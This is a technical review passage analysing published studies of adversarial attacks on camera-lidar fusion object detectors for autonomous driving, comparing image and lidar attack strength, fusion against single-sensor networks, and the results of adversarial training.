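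| Attack | EPNet, AP | EPNet, hidden | Frustum-PointNet, AP | Frustum-PointNet, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.83 | – | 85.08 | – |
| Plain grey sphere | 87.47 | 5.45% | 51.46 | 24.39% |
| Lidar only | 87.02 | 5.91% | 37.79 | 34.24% |
| Image only | 41.32 | 48.64% | 36.17 | 42.80% |
| Both | 25.63 | 63.19% | 23.52 | 55.60% |

EPNet's results agree with those for MMF. The lidar attack did barely more harm than the plain sphere, while the image attack more than halved AP. Abdelfattah and colleagues suggest that the image features protect EPNet against lidar attacks. They add that EPNet proposes many boxes for each car, one for every lidar point it assigns to the car, so a lidar attack would have to suppress them all.

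Changing the shape did much more damage when the image was also under attack, raising the share of hidden cars from 48.64% to 63.19%. A single-source test may therefore underestimate the leverage the lidar input gives an attacker, because an intact image compensates for the lidar's weakness. However, some of the extra damage may simply have come through the image, since the attacker could enlarge the object when changing its shape, which would leave more surface to paint.

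For Frustum-PointNet, which attack did more harm depended on the difficulty level. On easy cars, the lidar attack lowered AP from 91.17 to 37.36, while the image attack lowered it to 50.71. On hard cars, the image attack lowered AP from 81.00 to 31.07, and the lidar attack lowered it to 39.10. The easy-car result doesn't fit the claim in the paper's abstract that the image contributed more to the attack's success on both types of detector.

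Much of the lidar damage to Frustum-PointNet also came from the plain sphere, which lowered the score on moderate cars by 34 points without any use of the gradient. Abdelfattah and colleagues attribute this to the network's training on small regions that tightly enclosed a car and rarely included other objects on or around it. The network still found most cars under a looser overlap threshold, so the sphere mainly pushed boxes out of place. The lidar tests also selected points using the correct 2D boxes, whereas the image tests used boxes from the 2D detector, so the conditions for the two attacks weren't quite the same.

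### BEVFusion, TransFusion and other newer detectors

Newer detectors often use more data than AVOD, which gives an attacker more to alter. BEVFusion and DeepInteraction, for example, use images from six cameras and combine the current lidar sweep with nine or ten earlier ones. *AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) inserted a traffic cone into nuScenes scenes and altered the cone to hide it from both detectors. Because earlier observations can still contain evidence of an object after an attacker has altered the current one, the study simulated the cone in every lidar sweep. An attacker who can change only the latest sweep may therefore have less leverage through the lidar.

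Cui and colleagues used the gradient to choose the cone's colours, which changed only the images. They chose its shape, which affects both inputs, from a set of prepared candidates because the lidar simulation and the detectors include steps with no useful gradient. An attack that changes both inputs doesn't by itself show which one is weaker.

In *Probing Vulnerabilities of Vision-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, a 2025 workshop paper, Yang, Wang and colleagues attacked the fusion detector DAL in the driving simulator CARLA. With adversarial patches in a sequence of camera images, DAL's mAP was 0.20 for cars and 0.13 for pedestrians. Adding an adversarial object for the lidar brought both to zero, so the intact lidar had kept DAL working to some extent. But the paper gives neither DAL's clean score nor a result for attacking the lidar alone, so the experiment can't show which input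 gives an attacker more leverage.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues published the most detailed measurements for the camera in *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (2023). They attacked TransFusion and BEVFusion on nuScenes with ten steps of PGD. The table shows mAP when the attack changed only the images.

| ε (pixel values) | TransFusion | BEVFusion |
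|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 67.2 | 68.5 |
| 0.1 | 64.4 | 62.8 |
| 0.5 | 57.8 | 44.1 |
| 1 | 48.7 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 36.2 | 19.1 |
| 4 | 28.2 | 11.6 |
| 8 | 28.3 | 7.5 |

At ε = 2, TransFusion lost almost half its score and BEVFusion nearly three quarters. Random noise on the same images did far less damage. With Gaussian noise at the third of five severity levels, TransFusion scored 65.9 and BEVFusion 63.4.

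Losing the cameras is also much less harmful than this attack. In the missing-sensor tests described earlier, TransFusion scored 61.6 and BEVFusion 58.8 without any images. Those scores come from a different study, but the clean scores in the two studies are almost the same, so the comparison is probably fair. AVOD's low score with white images also suggested that bad images can be worse than none, and here a change of one or two pixel values is enough.

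*Fusion is Not Enough* also reports that camera patches cut mAP from 0.824 to 0.353, so an attacker can cause large losses without changing every pixel. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, patches covering 10% of each object's 2D box lowered BEVFusion to 29.1 and TransFusion to 46.5 when each object got a new patch in every frame. With one patch for each class of object, the scores were 61.4 and 65.0. An attacker who can't adapt the patches to each frame therefore has much less leverage through these detectors' cameras.

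Zhu and colleagues also attacked the point clouds, using a grid of four image budgets and four lidar budgets. BEVFusion was less robust than TransFusion when they attacked only the images and more robust when they attacked only the lidar. Both detectors faced the same budgets, so this reversal doesn't depend on how changes in pixel values are weighed against changes in metres.

They explain the reversal by the order in which the detectors use their inputs. TransFusion generates its first proposals from the lidar alone and brings in the images later. BEVFusion merges both sensors' features into one bird's-eye-view map before it proposes anything, so the images can help it when the lidar is under attack but can also corrupt its proposals. BEVFusion tended to be more vulnerable when Zhu and colleagues attacked both inputs, which fits this explanation.

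The reversal still doesn't show which input is weaker in either detector. Zhu and colleagues plot the lidar results without listing the scores, and they don't claim that a lidar perturbation budget in metres is equivalent to a camera budget in pixel values.

### What decides the answer

How a detector combines its inputs seems to matter most. MMF and EPNet attach image features to places where the lidar has found something, and corrupting these features can make the network discard good lidar evidence. TransFusion's lidar-only first stage limits the damage from perturbed images but leaves the lidar with less support. The same pattern may extend to other sensors. Zhou attributes the severe effect of camera attacks on camera–radar fusion to large changes in the camera features, which can dominate the fused features.

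The lidar format matters too, although the evidence for this is weaker. Wang and colleagues' explanation fits the contrast between AVOD and their YOLO networks, but a bird's-eye-view representation doesn't by itself make lidar the weaker input, because MMF also outputs boxes seen from above and was mainly vulnerable through its image input.

The choice of perturbation budget can change which input appears to give an attacker more leverage, even for a single detector. TransFusion loses 9 points of mAP under an image attack at ε = 0.5 and 31 points at ε = 2. A lidar attack that lowered its mAP by 20 points would therefore look stronger than the first image attack and weaker than the second. A table of losses over a range of budgets for each input would be more useful than a comparison at a single pair of budgets.

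The kind of change an attacker can make to the lidar points may matter as much as how far each point can move. Tu and colleagues and Abdelfattah and colleagues required the points to lie on the surface of a single object meant to work on every car in the dataset, and their lidar attacks on fusion detectors were weak. Yang, Ji and colleagues (*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, 2024) instead added a limited number of individual points above a car, subject to physical constraints, and could hide the car from a fusion detector without changing the image. A weak result for one kind of lidar attack is therefore poor evidence that the lidar input is safe.

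Which input gives more leverage also depends on the attacker's goal. Because of AVOD's anchor filter, an attacker who controls only the camera can hide a car but can't create one in empty space. An attacker who can add lidar points doesn't have this limitation. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of lidar spoofing that includes camera–lidar fusion detectors, finds that the goal also affects which detectors look robust. Detectors with better scores on clean data tolerated removed points better but were often more vulnerable to added points.

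## Comparisons between fusion networks and single-sensor networks

Testing whether fusion protects a detector requires comparing it with a single-sensor network of similar design under the same attack. Even if a fusion network suffers large losses, a network with only the attacked sensor might have lost more. Two studies of 2D detectors disagree on this question. Wang and colleagues (final version January 2022) conclude that fusion networks are more robust to single-source attacks than single-sensor networks. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (first published in 2021) concludes that a network with three sources does not necessarily do better than a network with one.

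### Four matched YOLO networks

Wang and colleagues chose 2D detection because it let them compare fusion networks directly with a camera-only network. In addition to the early-fusion and late-fusion versions of YOLOv4 described earlier, they built one version that receives only the image and another that receives only the two lidar channels. They trained all four on a tenth of the Waymo frames, starting from scratch because weights pretrained on photographs might have led the fusion networks to rely on the image and ignore the lidar.

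| Network | Clean mAP |
|---|---|
| Image only | 0.322 |
| Depth only | 0.238 |
| Early fusion | 0.361 |
| Late fusion | 0.350 |

The early-fusion and image-only networks are the best-matched pair, since they differ only in the number of input channels. The late-fusion network is larger because it has a second feature extractor, so any advantage it has over the image-only network could come partly from its size.

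The main attacks use PGD to raise the regression loss. The attacker can change the whole image, the whole point cloud, or only the part of either that lies inside cars' bounding boxes. Wang and colleagues plotted mAP against a range of budgets for each attack but did not list the scores.

The fusion networks outperform the single-sensor networks in all four plots. The early-fusion network is much more robust than the image-only network when the attacker can change the whole image. Both fusion networks do far better than the depth-only network under lidar attacks. Early fusion clearly outperforms late fusion only under whole-image attacks, and the two are nearly equal under the other three attacks.

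The attacks inside cars' bounding boxes may have been too narrow to reveal differences between the networks. The mAP averages over cars, pedestrians and cyclists, so two thirds of it comes from pedestrians and cyclists, which mostly lie outside the altered area. The attacks will do some damage to the detection of these objects, because YOLO's features depend on each object's surroundings, but an attack that ruined only car detection would still leave most of the score intact.

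Wang and colleagues also tried black-box transfer attacks. On images, these did less damage than white-box attacks. On lidar, they describe both kinds of attack as equally ineffective. The fusion networks' good results under lidar attacks therefore partly reflect weak attacks.

A fusion network can also resist lidar attacks by making little use of the lidar, as the early-fusion network apparently did on KITTI, but a depth-only network can't do this. Most other conclusions were the same on KITTI as on Waymo.

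### How much protection a higher curve shows

A fusion network that scores higher on clean data can stay ahead under attack even if it loses at least as large a share of its score as a single-sensor network. If an attack halved the mAP of both the image-only and early-fusion networks, their scores would fall to 0.161 and 0.181, and fusion would lead only because it was more accurate to begin with. Wang and colleagues describe early fusion as much more robust under whole-image attacks, which suggests a larger difference than this. For the other attacks, it is harder to tell how much of the lead already existed on clean data.

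The higher curves also meet only the weaker of the two standards for fusion described earlier. The stricter one compares an attacked fusion network with a network that uses only the intact sensor. When the attacker changes the image, that is the depth-only network, with an mAP of 0.238. Early fusion falls below this after losing 34% of its clean score, and late fusion after losing 32%. When the attacker changes the lidar, the comparison is with the image-only network, with an mAP of 0.322. Early fusion falls below this after losing only 11% of its clean score, and late fusion after losing 8%.

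Wang and colleagues don't discuss their results in these terms, but they note that all the models they compared perform very badly at large image budgets, which presumably puts the fusion networks below 0.238. If so, a clean lidar input could have helped the fusion networks do better than a camera-only network, but they would still have done worse than a network with no camera.

With only 202 test frames, the difference of 0.011 between early and late fusion on clean data could easily be chance. If cyclists are rare in those frames, as they usually are in driving data, a handful of detections may determine a third of the mAP.

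### Three sources on KITTI

*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* attacks one of its detector's three input sources at a time, leaving the other two clean. The sources are a colour image, a depth map made by projecting lidar points onto the image, and a second depth map that another network estimates from a pair of stereo cameras. Each source has its own Darknet19 feature extractor, and a YOLO layer predicts 2D boxes from the combined features.

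The study tests two standard late-fusion methods. Concatenation fusion places the three sets of features side by side and learns how to combine them. Mean fusion averages the outputs of three single-source networks just before the YOLO layer. The attack uses ten steps of PGD with a budget of 16/256 for whichever source it targets.

The table shows AP for cars of moderate difficulty. The last column gives the clean score of a network trained on only the other two sources. The study calls this network an "oracle" because using it requires knowing which source to leave out.

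| Attacked source | Concatenation fusion | Mean fusion | Network without the attacked source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 93.6 | – |
| Image | 14.3 | 12.6 | 90.4 |
| Lidar depth | 1.58 | 3.16 | 93.2 |
| Stereo depth | 3.57 | 3.08 | 92.8 |

Concatenation fusion did no better on pedestrians and cyclists, scoring between 4.6 and 12.3 under attack. These losses are far too large to be sampling error, because the standard deviation of the clean scores across three splits of the validation data was only 1.3 points for cars and 4.7 for pedestrians and cyclists.

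Missing information can't explain the collapse either. For cars, a network trained on the image alone scores 92.9, one trained on lidar depth alone scores 87.0, and one trained on stereo depth alone scores 88.3. Each source is nearly enough for this task by itself, yet the fusion network collapses when only one of them is changed and the other two are intact.

*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* describes mean fusion as a soft vote between the sources, but the average doesn't limit how much any one source can change the result. If two clean sources each give a car a score of 4 and the attacked source gives it −20, the average is −4 and the detector misses the car, which a simple majority vote would have detected.

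Similar failures occurred outside driving. In a network that recognises actions from video, motion and sound, attacking any one source cut the accuracy of concatenation fusion from 30.2% to 0.0%. In a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative from text, sound and video, attacks lowered accuracy from 79.8% to between 39.5% and 56.9% (guessing would give 50%).

The KITTI experiment differs from a real camera fault because the attack changes each input separately, after the stereo depth has been computed. The stereo depth map comes from camera images, so a fault in one of those cameras could corrupt both the image and the depth. The attack therefore leaves the detector with two clean sources more reliably than a real fault might.

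### The missing single-source scores

The study states that its fusion networks are "not significantly better than a unimodal [single-source] model under the same attack" on KITTI. It doesn't list the attacked single-source scores, so readers can't check the difference directly. But because AP can't be negative, concatenation fusion's advantage for cars is at most 14.3 points under the image attack, 3.57 under the stereo attack and 1.58 under the lidar attack.

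That limit supports the claim at this budget, especially for the two depth maps. But an attack strong enough to bring every network close to zero makes them all look equally fragile, even if one would have held up much better against a weaker attack. The KITTI results therefore establish that two clean sources don't prevent failure at 16/256, but leave open whether they help at smaller budgets.

The comparison with two-source networks avoids this problem because those networks aren't attacked. By the stricter test, standard late fusion falls short by 76 points for cars when the image is attacked and by about 90 when either depth map is attacked.

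### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Budget size is probably the simplest explanation. On a scale from 0 to 255, 16/256 is a change of about 16, eight times the value of 2 that Wang and colleagues used for adversarial training. Their attack plots cover a range of budgets, and they too report that all the models do very badly at the largest ones. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, BEVFusion's performance also depended steeply on the image budget. The two studies could therefore agree at large budgets and differ only because one also tested smaller ones. Nobody has checked this by running both sets of networks over the same range of budgets.

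The two lidar attacks differ in kind as well as size. Wang and colleagues' attacker moves lidar points and so can't set each pixel's depth independently. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* lets the attacker change every pixel of the depth map, including pixels where the lidar recorded nothing. If that map covered 80 metres on a linear scale, a change of 16/256 would equal 5 metres, far more than the 0.3 metres in Wang and colleagues' training. This seems a likely reason why the effect of lidar attacks differed so much between the two studies, but it doesn't explain their disagreement about image attacks.

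The attacks also differed in that Wang and colleagues maximised only the regression loss, while the KITTI study used the whole YOLO loss, which includes the network's confidence that an object is present and its choice of class. An attack on confidence can remove boxes or create false ones, whereas an attack on regression mainly has to move boxes far enough to fail the overlap test. Attacking only regression may well leave more of the score intact, although neither study tested both losses on the same networks.

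Differences in training might also matter. Wang and colleagues trained each fusion network as a whole, from random weights. For the KITTI networks, *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* first trained a complete detector for each source for about 500 epochs, then trained a fusion layer on top for about 120 more. This gave each source a strong detector, and may have given each enough influence to override the others. A network trained as a whole could instead come to depend mostly on one source and be hard to attack through the rest. Neither study isolated the effect of training by changing only the training procedure.

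The detectors also differ in clean accuracy, and the effect of this difference on robustness was not tested. An AP of 93.5 for KITTI cars isn't directly comparable with an mAP of 0.361 across three classes on Waymo. A detector that finds only the easiest objects may lose them more slowly under attack than one that also finds difficult objects, because easy objects have larger confidence margins. But a poorly trained detector might be more fragile throughout. The small Waymo test set makes the gaps between curves less certain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain why fusion stayed ahead under four kinds of attack and mostly did so again on KITTI.

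Of these explanations, the perturbation budget has the most support, since Wang and colleagues' own observation at large ε agrees with it. It would also make the two conclusions compatible, because a second source could reduce the damage from a small perturbation and still fail against a larger one.

### Early fusion against late fusion

Wang and colleagues' result that early fusion is more robust has less support than their result about fusion in general. In the 2020 version of the study, they concluded the opposite. They tested whether detectors trained on KITTI could find a car directly in front, using 66 test samples that contained one. Late fusion was more robust than both early fusion and the image-only network. Early fusion behaved much like the image-only network, which they attributed to the two networks' similar structure.

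The lidar input had almost no effect on that version's early-fusion network. Attacking the lidar or switching it off changed AP by at most 0.002 from its clean value of 0.607. One of the two tests lowered late fusion's AP from 0.603 to 0.345, so late fusion evidently used the lidar more. That may be why it withstood image attacks better, although an image attack still lowered both networks' AP to below 0.07.

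The change of dataset can't fully explain the reversal, because the final version reports mostly the same conclusions on KITTI as on Waymo. The attack also changed. In the 2020 version, it lowered the network's confidence that an object was present, while in the final version it raised the regression loss. Early fusion could preserve box positions better under attack but lose more detections, though this is only a guess without results for both attacks on the same pair of networks.

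*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* also favours late fusion, though its evidence comes from other tasks. In one test, the networks recognise an action from several frames of a video, one of which has been attacked. The early-fusion network joins the frames before extracting features, and the late-fusion network processes each frame separately and averages the outputs.

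| Number of frames | Early fusion, clean | Early fusion, attacked | Late fusion, clean | Late fusion, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.7% | 16.3% | 72.4% | 46.9% |
| 3 | 70.2% | 20.8% | 73.0% | 62.0% |
| 4 | 68.3% | 20.0% | 74.0% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 70.9% | 22.5% | 73.5% | 67.0% |

With five frames, late fusion loses only 6.5 points. This is good evidence that extra clean inputs can protect a network, although in the same study's KITTI results, averaging three sources gave almost no protection. Frames from one video share much more information than a photograph and a depth map do. If the averaged outputs were probabilities, the attacked frame's output would also have been limited to between 0 and 1, so it couldn't have outweighed the others as a score of −20 can.

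In a second test, on film reviews, an early-fusion transformer scored between 15.9% and 27.5% under attack, while late fusion scored between 39% and 57%. Because the task has only two classes, late fusion's scores are still close to guessing or worse. It did better mainly because the attacker reversed fewer of its answers.

The study suggests that early fusion lets the attacked input interfere with feature extraction for the clean inputs, while late fusion keeps the clean features mostly separate until the end. This explanation is plausible but predicts the wrong result for Wang and colleagues' final networks. Late fusion protects the clean features only up to the fusion step, and later stages can still give the corrupted features too much weight. Neither study varied the point of fusion while holding the number of weights, the training and the attack constant across both tasks, so developers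 have little basis for choosing between early and late fusion on robustness alone.

### The same comparison for newer 3D detectors

The stricter standard may be harder to meet in 3D detection than results for 2D boxes suggest, because the lidar-only alternative is much stronger in 3D. *Fusion is Not Enough* points out that the best lidar-only detectors, and fusion detectors with their cameras removed, outperform camera-only detectors in 3D. In Wang and colleagues' 2D networks, the image was the better single source.

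Scores from earlier sections allow a rough comparison between TransFusion and single-sensor detectors on nuScenes. When its images are attacked at ε = 1, TransFusion still has a higher mAP (48.7) than the camera-only detector PETR has on clean images (37.0), so it would almost certainly beat PETR under the same attack. But TransFusion's lidar-only version, which an image attack can't affect, scores 65.1, about 16 points higher than the attacked fusion version.

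BEVFusion scores 30.7 under the same attack, which is below PETR's clean score, so even the weaker comparison can't be settled until someone attacks PETR too. The single-sensor scores also come from a different study than the attacks, and newer camera-only detectors may do better than PETR. These uncertainties are small compared with the gap between 48.7 and 65.1.

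## Adversarial training on one input or on both

Adversarial training, the usual way to make a network withstand attacks, trains the network on perturbed inputs generated to fool it as it learns. This works reasonably well for camera-only detectors, though it lowers their accuracy on unperturbed inputs. It worked much less well when Wang and colleagues tried it on their fusion networks. Training on image attacks sometimes made a network less robust to those same attacks, and training on attacks against either input usually made it less robust to attacks against the other.

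### The training problem

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on clean data. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss under the strongest allowed attack:

minimise over θ: E[ max L( f(x₁ + δ₁·m₁, x₂ + δ₂·m₂; θ), y ) ], with ‖δ₁‖ ≤ ε and ‖δ₂‖ ≤ γ

The inner maximization over the image change δ₁ and the lidar change δ₂ is the attack described earlier. Image-only training fixes δ₂ at zero, lidar-only training fixes δ₁ at zero, and joint training perturbs both inputs in every frame.

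Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a deep network, so training alternates between perturbing a batch of data against the current weights and updating the weights on the perturbed batch. With ten steps of PGD, each update takes eleven gradient computations instead of one. Wang and colleagues reduced this to two by starting from a random change within the budget and taking a single step of the fast gradient sign method. Their budgets were ε = 2 for the image and γ = 0.3 metres for the lidar. Adversarial training lasted 25 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 300 for ordinary training. They then tested the networks with PGD, which is stronger than the training attack.

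They trained each fusion network in six ways, perturbing the image, the lidar or both, either everywhere or only inside cars' bounding boxes.

### Training on one source

Whole-image training did the most damage, lowering early fusion's clean mAP on Waymo from 0.361 to 0.200, below the lidar-only network's 0.238. The adversarially trained network also did worse under whole-image attacks than the one without adversarial training, except at large budgets, where every network did very badly. Late fusion became more robust to whole-image attacks, but not to attacks inside the boxes.

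Training on image attacks inside the boxes brought little improvement against either kind of image attack, but it was still a better choice than training on whole-image attacks. It did nearly as well under whole-image attacks and much better under attacks inside the boxes.

The image-only network responded to adversarial training more as expected. Whole-image training made it more robust to whole-image attacks up to about ε = 5. After this training, it did about as well as the fusion networks under attacks inside the boxes. This last result doesn't fit Wang and colleagues' conclusion that fusion networks are more robust than single-sensor networks both before and after adversarial training.

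Lidar training cost less and achieved more:

| Lidar training on Waymo | Early fusion, clean mAP | Late fusion, clean mAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.361 | 0.350 |
| Whole point cloud | 0.301 | 0.295 |
| Inside car boxes | 0.338 | 0.331 |

Both kinds of adversarial training on lidar clearly improved early fusion's robustness to whole-lidar attacks. But networks without adversarial training did better than any of the adversarially trained ones against lidar attacks inside the bounding boxes. Those attacks did little damage to begin with, so adversarial training could add little robustness, and the trained networks had already lost some accuracy on clean inputs.

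Whole-image training also helped against image attacks transferred from the image-only network. But that network had also been adversarially trained, so the attack changed along with the defence. When Wang and colleagues instead trained the early-fusion network on transferred perturbations, its accuracy on clean inputs collapsed.

### Harm to the other source

Adversarial training on whole-image attacks made both fusion networks far less robust to lidar attacks. Training on image attacks inside the boxes caused a smaller but still noticeable loss. Training on lidar attacks usually made the networks less robust to image attacks, though the effect was weaker. The exception was late fusion trained on lidar attacks inside the boxes, which did as well under image attacks as it did without adversarial training.

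One possible cause, based on the linear model, is that when the image is always perturbed in training and the lidar is always clean, the network can lower its loss by taking more of the shared information from the lidar, which makes it more vulnerable to lidar errors. This shift alone would not explain why whole-image training made early fusion less robust to attacks on either input, since relying less on the image should make the network more robust to image attacks.

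A simpler explanation is the loss of clean accuracy. A network that starts at 0.200 will score below one that starts at 0.361 under any mild attack, even if it is no more sensitive to that attack than before. The original early-fusion network would have to lose 45% of its score under a lidar attack just to fall to the trained network's clean score. The exception fits this explanation, since late fusion lost only 0.019 of its clean mAP in that training. To separate the two causes, researchers could report the share of its clean score that each network keeps under attack. Wang and colleagues only plot the scores, and describe the whole effect as a "cross-channel externality".

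AVOD gives better evidence of a real shift between the sources. Whole-image training on KITTI lowered its clean mAP by only 8%, from 0.744 to 0.685. This training made the detector slightly more robust to image attacks and less robust to lidar attacks, as the linear model predicts. Lidar training had the opposite effect on robustness.

### Training on both sources

Joint training avoided some of these problems. On Waymo, it made early fusion more robust to both whole-image and whole-lidar attacks than the same network without adversarial training, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement "isn't especially striking". Late fusion still did worse under image attacks than it had without adversarial training. All the jointly trained fusion networks resisted whole-lidar attacks better than their counterparts without adversarial training, but did worse under lidar attacks inside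 the boxes.

Joint training inside the boxes almost always worked better than joint training on whole inputs, even when the test attack covered the whole image or point cloud. This is surprising, because a network normally does best against the kind of attack it was trained on.

Box-restricted training may be flawed, because the edge of the perturbed area coincides with the edge of the car's true box. A network could learn to detect this edge, which would make it seem robust in any test that restricts attacks in the same way. The results suggest that this didn't happen much. Box-restricted training helped little against attacks inside the boxes, and whole-input attacks don't create this edge, so it can't explain good results against them.

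Joint training worked better for AVOD, leaving it about as robust to lidar attacks as lidar training did and far more robust to image attacks. From the KITTI experiments, Wang and colleagues conclude that training on one source can protect that source, but that protecting the whole detector requires joint training. They judge single-source training more harshly in their main text, based on the Waymo results.

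### Clean scores on KITTI

The table shows mAP on clean KITTI data after each kind of training. AVOD's scores cover only cars, while the YOLO networks' scores cover all three classes.

| Network | No attacks | Image | Image, in boxes | Lidar | Lidar, in boxes | Both | Both, in boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.441 | 0.346 | 0.380 | – | – | – | – |
| Depth only | 0.323 | – | – | 0.259 | 0.274 | – | – |
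| Early fusion | 0.478 | 0.411 | 0.441 | 0.398 | 0.412 | 0.424 | 0.446 |
| Late fusion | 0.450 | 0.403 | 0.422 | 0.403 | 0.417 | 0.405 | 0.428 |
| AVOD | 0.744 | 0.685 | 0.709 | 0.653 | 0.699 | 0.672 | 0.713 |

Training with attacks restricted to the boxes preserved more clean accuracy in every row. Part of this advantage is automatic for the YOLO networks because the attacks cover only cars. The networks learn to detect pedestrians and cyclists from nearly clean data, and those two classes make up two thirds of the mAP. But AVOD shows the same advantage on cars alone, so restricting the attack seems to have a real benefit as well.

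After whole-image training, early fusion lost 14% of its clean score on KITTI, far less than the 45% it lost on Waymo. The image-only network lost 22% on KITTI, more than either fusion network. On Waymo, Wang and colleagues had found that the image-only network's loss was comparable to fusion's or smaller, and suggested that the trouble with adversarial training was specific to fusion. The clean scores on KITTI don't support that suggestion.

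Some of the smaller differences probably have little to do with the attacks. On KITTI, early fusion's clean mAP fell by 0.080 after lidar training, more than after image training, although the model made hardly any use of the lidar and perturbing it should have had little effect. The drop was only 0.054 after joint training, which perturbs the lidar in the same way and the image as well. Variation between training runs and a test set of only 118 frames could easily produce differences of this size.

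### Was the training attack too strong?

Wang and colleagues blame the threat model, the assumptions about what an attacker can change. They argue that an attacker who can alter every pixel is unrealistically strong, and that training against one makes a network's predictions too conservative. In their example, a late-fusion network trained against whole-image attacks predicts a far too large box around a car in a clean image.

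Oversized boxes could explain much of the lost accuracy. If a detector finds every car but makes each box 20% too wide and 20% too high, the overlap is 1/1.44, or 69%. KITTI requires 70%, so all of these detections would count as wrong. The training attack also maximised only the regression loss, which covers box position and size, so it's plausible that training affected box sizes in particular. But a single picture doesn't show how common the problem was.

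Adversarial training has helped other detectors withstand much stronger attacks on the whole image, so letting an attacker change every pixel doesn't by itself make such training fail. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, studied camera-only detectors with a budget of ε = 8, four times as large as Wang and colleagues'. On a dataset of everyday photographs, Faster R-CNN with ordinary training had a clean AP of 80.4, which fell to 0.2 or less under three kinds of PGD attack. Adversarial training lowered the clean AP to 58.5 but raised the scores under attack to between 19.0 and 40.3. These scores require an overlap of only 50%, so they wouldn't reveal boxes that were moderately too large.

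The one-step attack used in training is another possible cause. A network might learn to resist a single step without learning to resist the PGD attack used in the test. Wang and colleagues do not report testing the trained networks against the one-step attack, which would show whether this happened. One-step training did make their image-only network more robust to PGD, so it would have to fail specifically for fusion networks. Li and colleagues used a different shortcut, which reuses each gradient for both the attack and the weight update, and found that it gave about the same robustness as full PGD training with a fraction of the computation.

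The short training schedule is a weaker explanation. Wang and colleagues also trained the networks until they converged, which took much longer, and saw no improvement in robustness. Li and colleagues gained little from longer training. The schedule also can't explain most of the lost clean accuracy. Lidar training inside the boxes used the same 25 epochs and reached a clean accuracy of 0.338, so the schedule alone probably accounts for no more than about 0.023 of the 0.161 that early fusion lost in whole-image training. Stronger perturbations may still need more epochs than mild ones.

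How the network starts out seems to matter more. Li and colleagues adversarially trained Faster R-CNN from three starting points with the same optimiser and learning rate. (A backbone is the part of a detector that extracts features, which developers usually train on photographs first.)

| Starting point | Clean AP | AP under attack on the classification loss |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone trained on clean photographs | 44.6 | 15.7 |
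| Complete detector trained on clean images | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Backbone adversarially trained on photographs | 64.7 | 29.0 |

Wang and colleagues used no pretrained weights on Waymo. If this also applied to adversarial training, the networks had to learn to detect objects and resist attacks at the same time, from scratch. On KITTI, they started from the Waymo weights, and early fusion lost much less clean accuracy than on Waymo. This is only circumstantial evidence that pretraining helps, because the datasets also differ. Starting from an adversarially trained image backbone might help a fusion network, but it would strengthen only the camera branch unless someone trained a matching lidar backbone.

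The biggest effects, such as the fall from 0.361 to 0.200, are too large to be chance, even with a small test set of 202 frames. But another training run or a larger test set might well reverse some of the slight gains from joint training.

### The objective that remains untested

In their joint training, Wang and colleagues perturbed both sources at once, as TrainASN does, so they did not test the worst-source objective that Kim and Ghosh recommend for random noise. As the linear model showed, the joint objective under attack can have the same value whether the shared information is divided well or badly.

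Joint training also never pairs a perturbed image with a clean point cloud, as a single-source attack on the camera does, so the network cannot learn to use intact lidar data to correct a corrupted image. Training on the worst source would provide both this pairing and the reverse, a clean image with a perturbed point cloud. With one-step attacks, it would take roughly twice as much computation as joint training, because every batch needs two separate attacks.

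Kim and Ghosh also alternate clean and noisy batches to protect clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues' objective includes only the loss on perturbed data. This may be one reason box-restricted training, which leaves most of each scene clean, worked better.

The closest test is in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, which trained a three-source network with the latent ensemble layer on clean data and on perturbations of each source in turn. This training resembles TrainSSNAlt because it never selects the worst source. The table compares the network with ordinary concatenation fusion on KITTI at moderate difficulty.

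| Attacked source | Cars, ordinary | Cars, trained in turn | Cyclists, ordinary | Cyclists, trained in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 71.4 | 87.7 | 80.0 |
| Image | 14.3 | 3.95 | 12.3 | 13.9 |
| Lidar depth | 1.58 | 6.83 | 8.82 | 24.8 |
| Stereo depth | 3.57 | 9.39 | 7.23 | 24.7 |

For cars, the trained network lost 22 points on clean data and became more vulnerable to image attacks, although its training included perturbed images. The gains elsewhere were small compared with the remaining losses. The two networks differ in both fusion layer and training, so the comparison can't separate their effects. A gated fusion layer with similar training did much better, which suggests that the ensemble layer contributed to the poor results.

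In the study's action-recognition task, the same approach left clean accuracy about the same, at 30.5% compared with 30.2% without it, and raised accuracy under attack from zero to between 6.6% and 12.0%. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* doesn't try adversarial training of whole networks, including the feature extractors, on the grounds that it needs too much computation and lowers clean accuracy.

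### Five versions of AVOD under image attack

Park and colleagues tried several defences on AVOD and repeated their two image attacks on the same vehicles. Lower attack success rates mean a better defence.

| Training | Disappearance success | False-object success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 89% |
| Images with distortions such as fog and snow | 92% | 85% |
| MaxSSN loss | 87% | 81% |
| MaxSSN loss and latent ensemble layer | 80% | 39% |
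| Adversarial training | 63% | 51% |

Training on weather and other distortions made almost no difference. Training with the MaxSSN loss, which uses random noise, helped only slightly, as one would expect given that random noise differs from an attack. Adding the latent ensemble layer more than halved the success rate of attacks that create false objects, and this version resisted them better than the adversarially trained one. Park and colleagues don't explain why the layer helped so much more with false objects than with disappearances.

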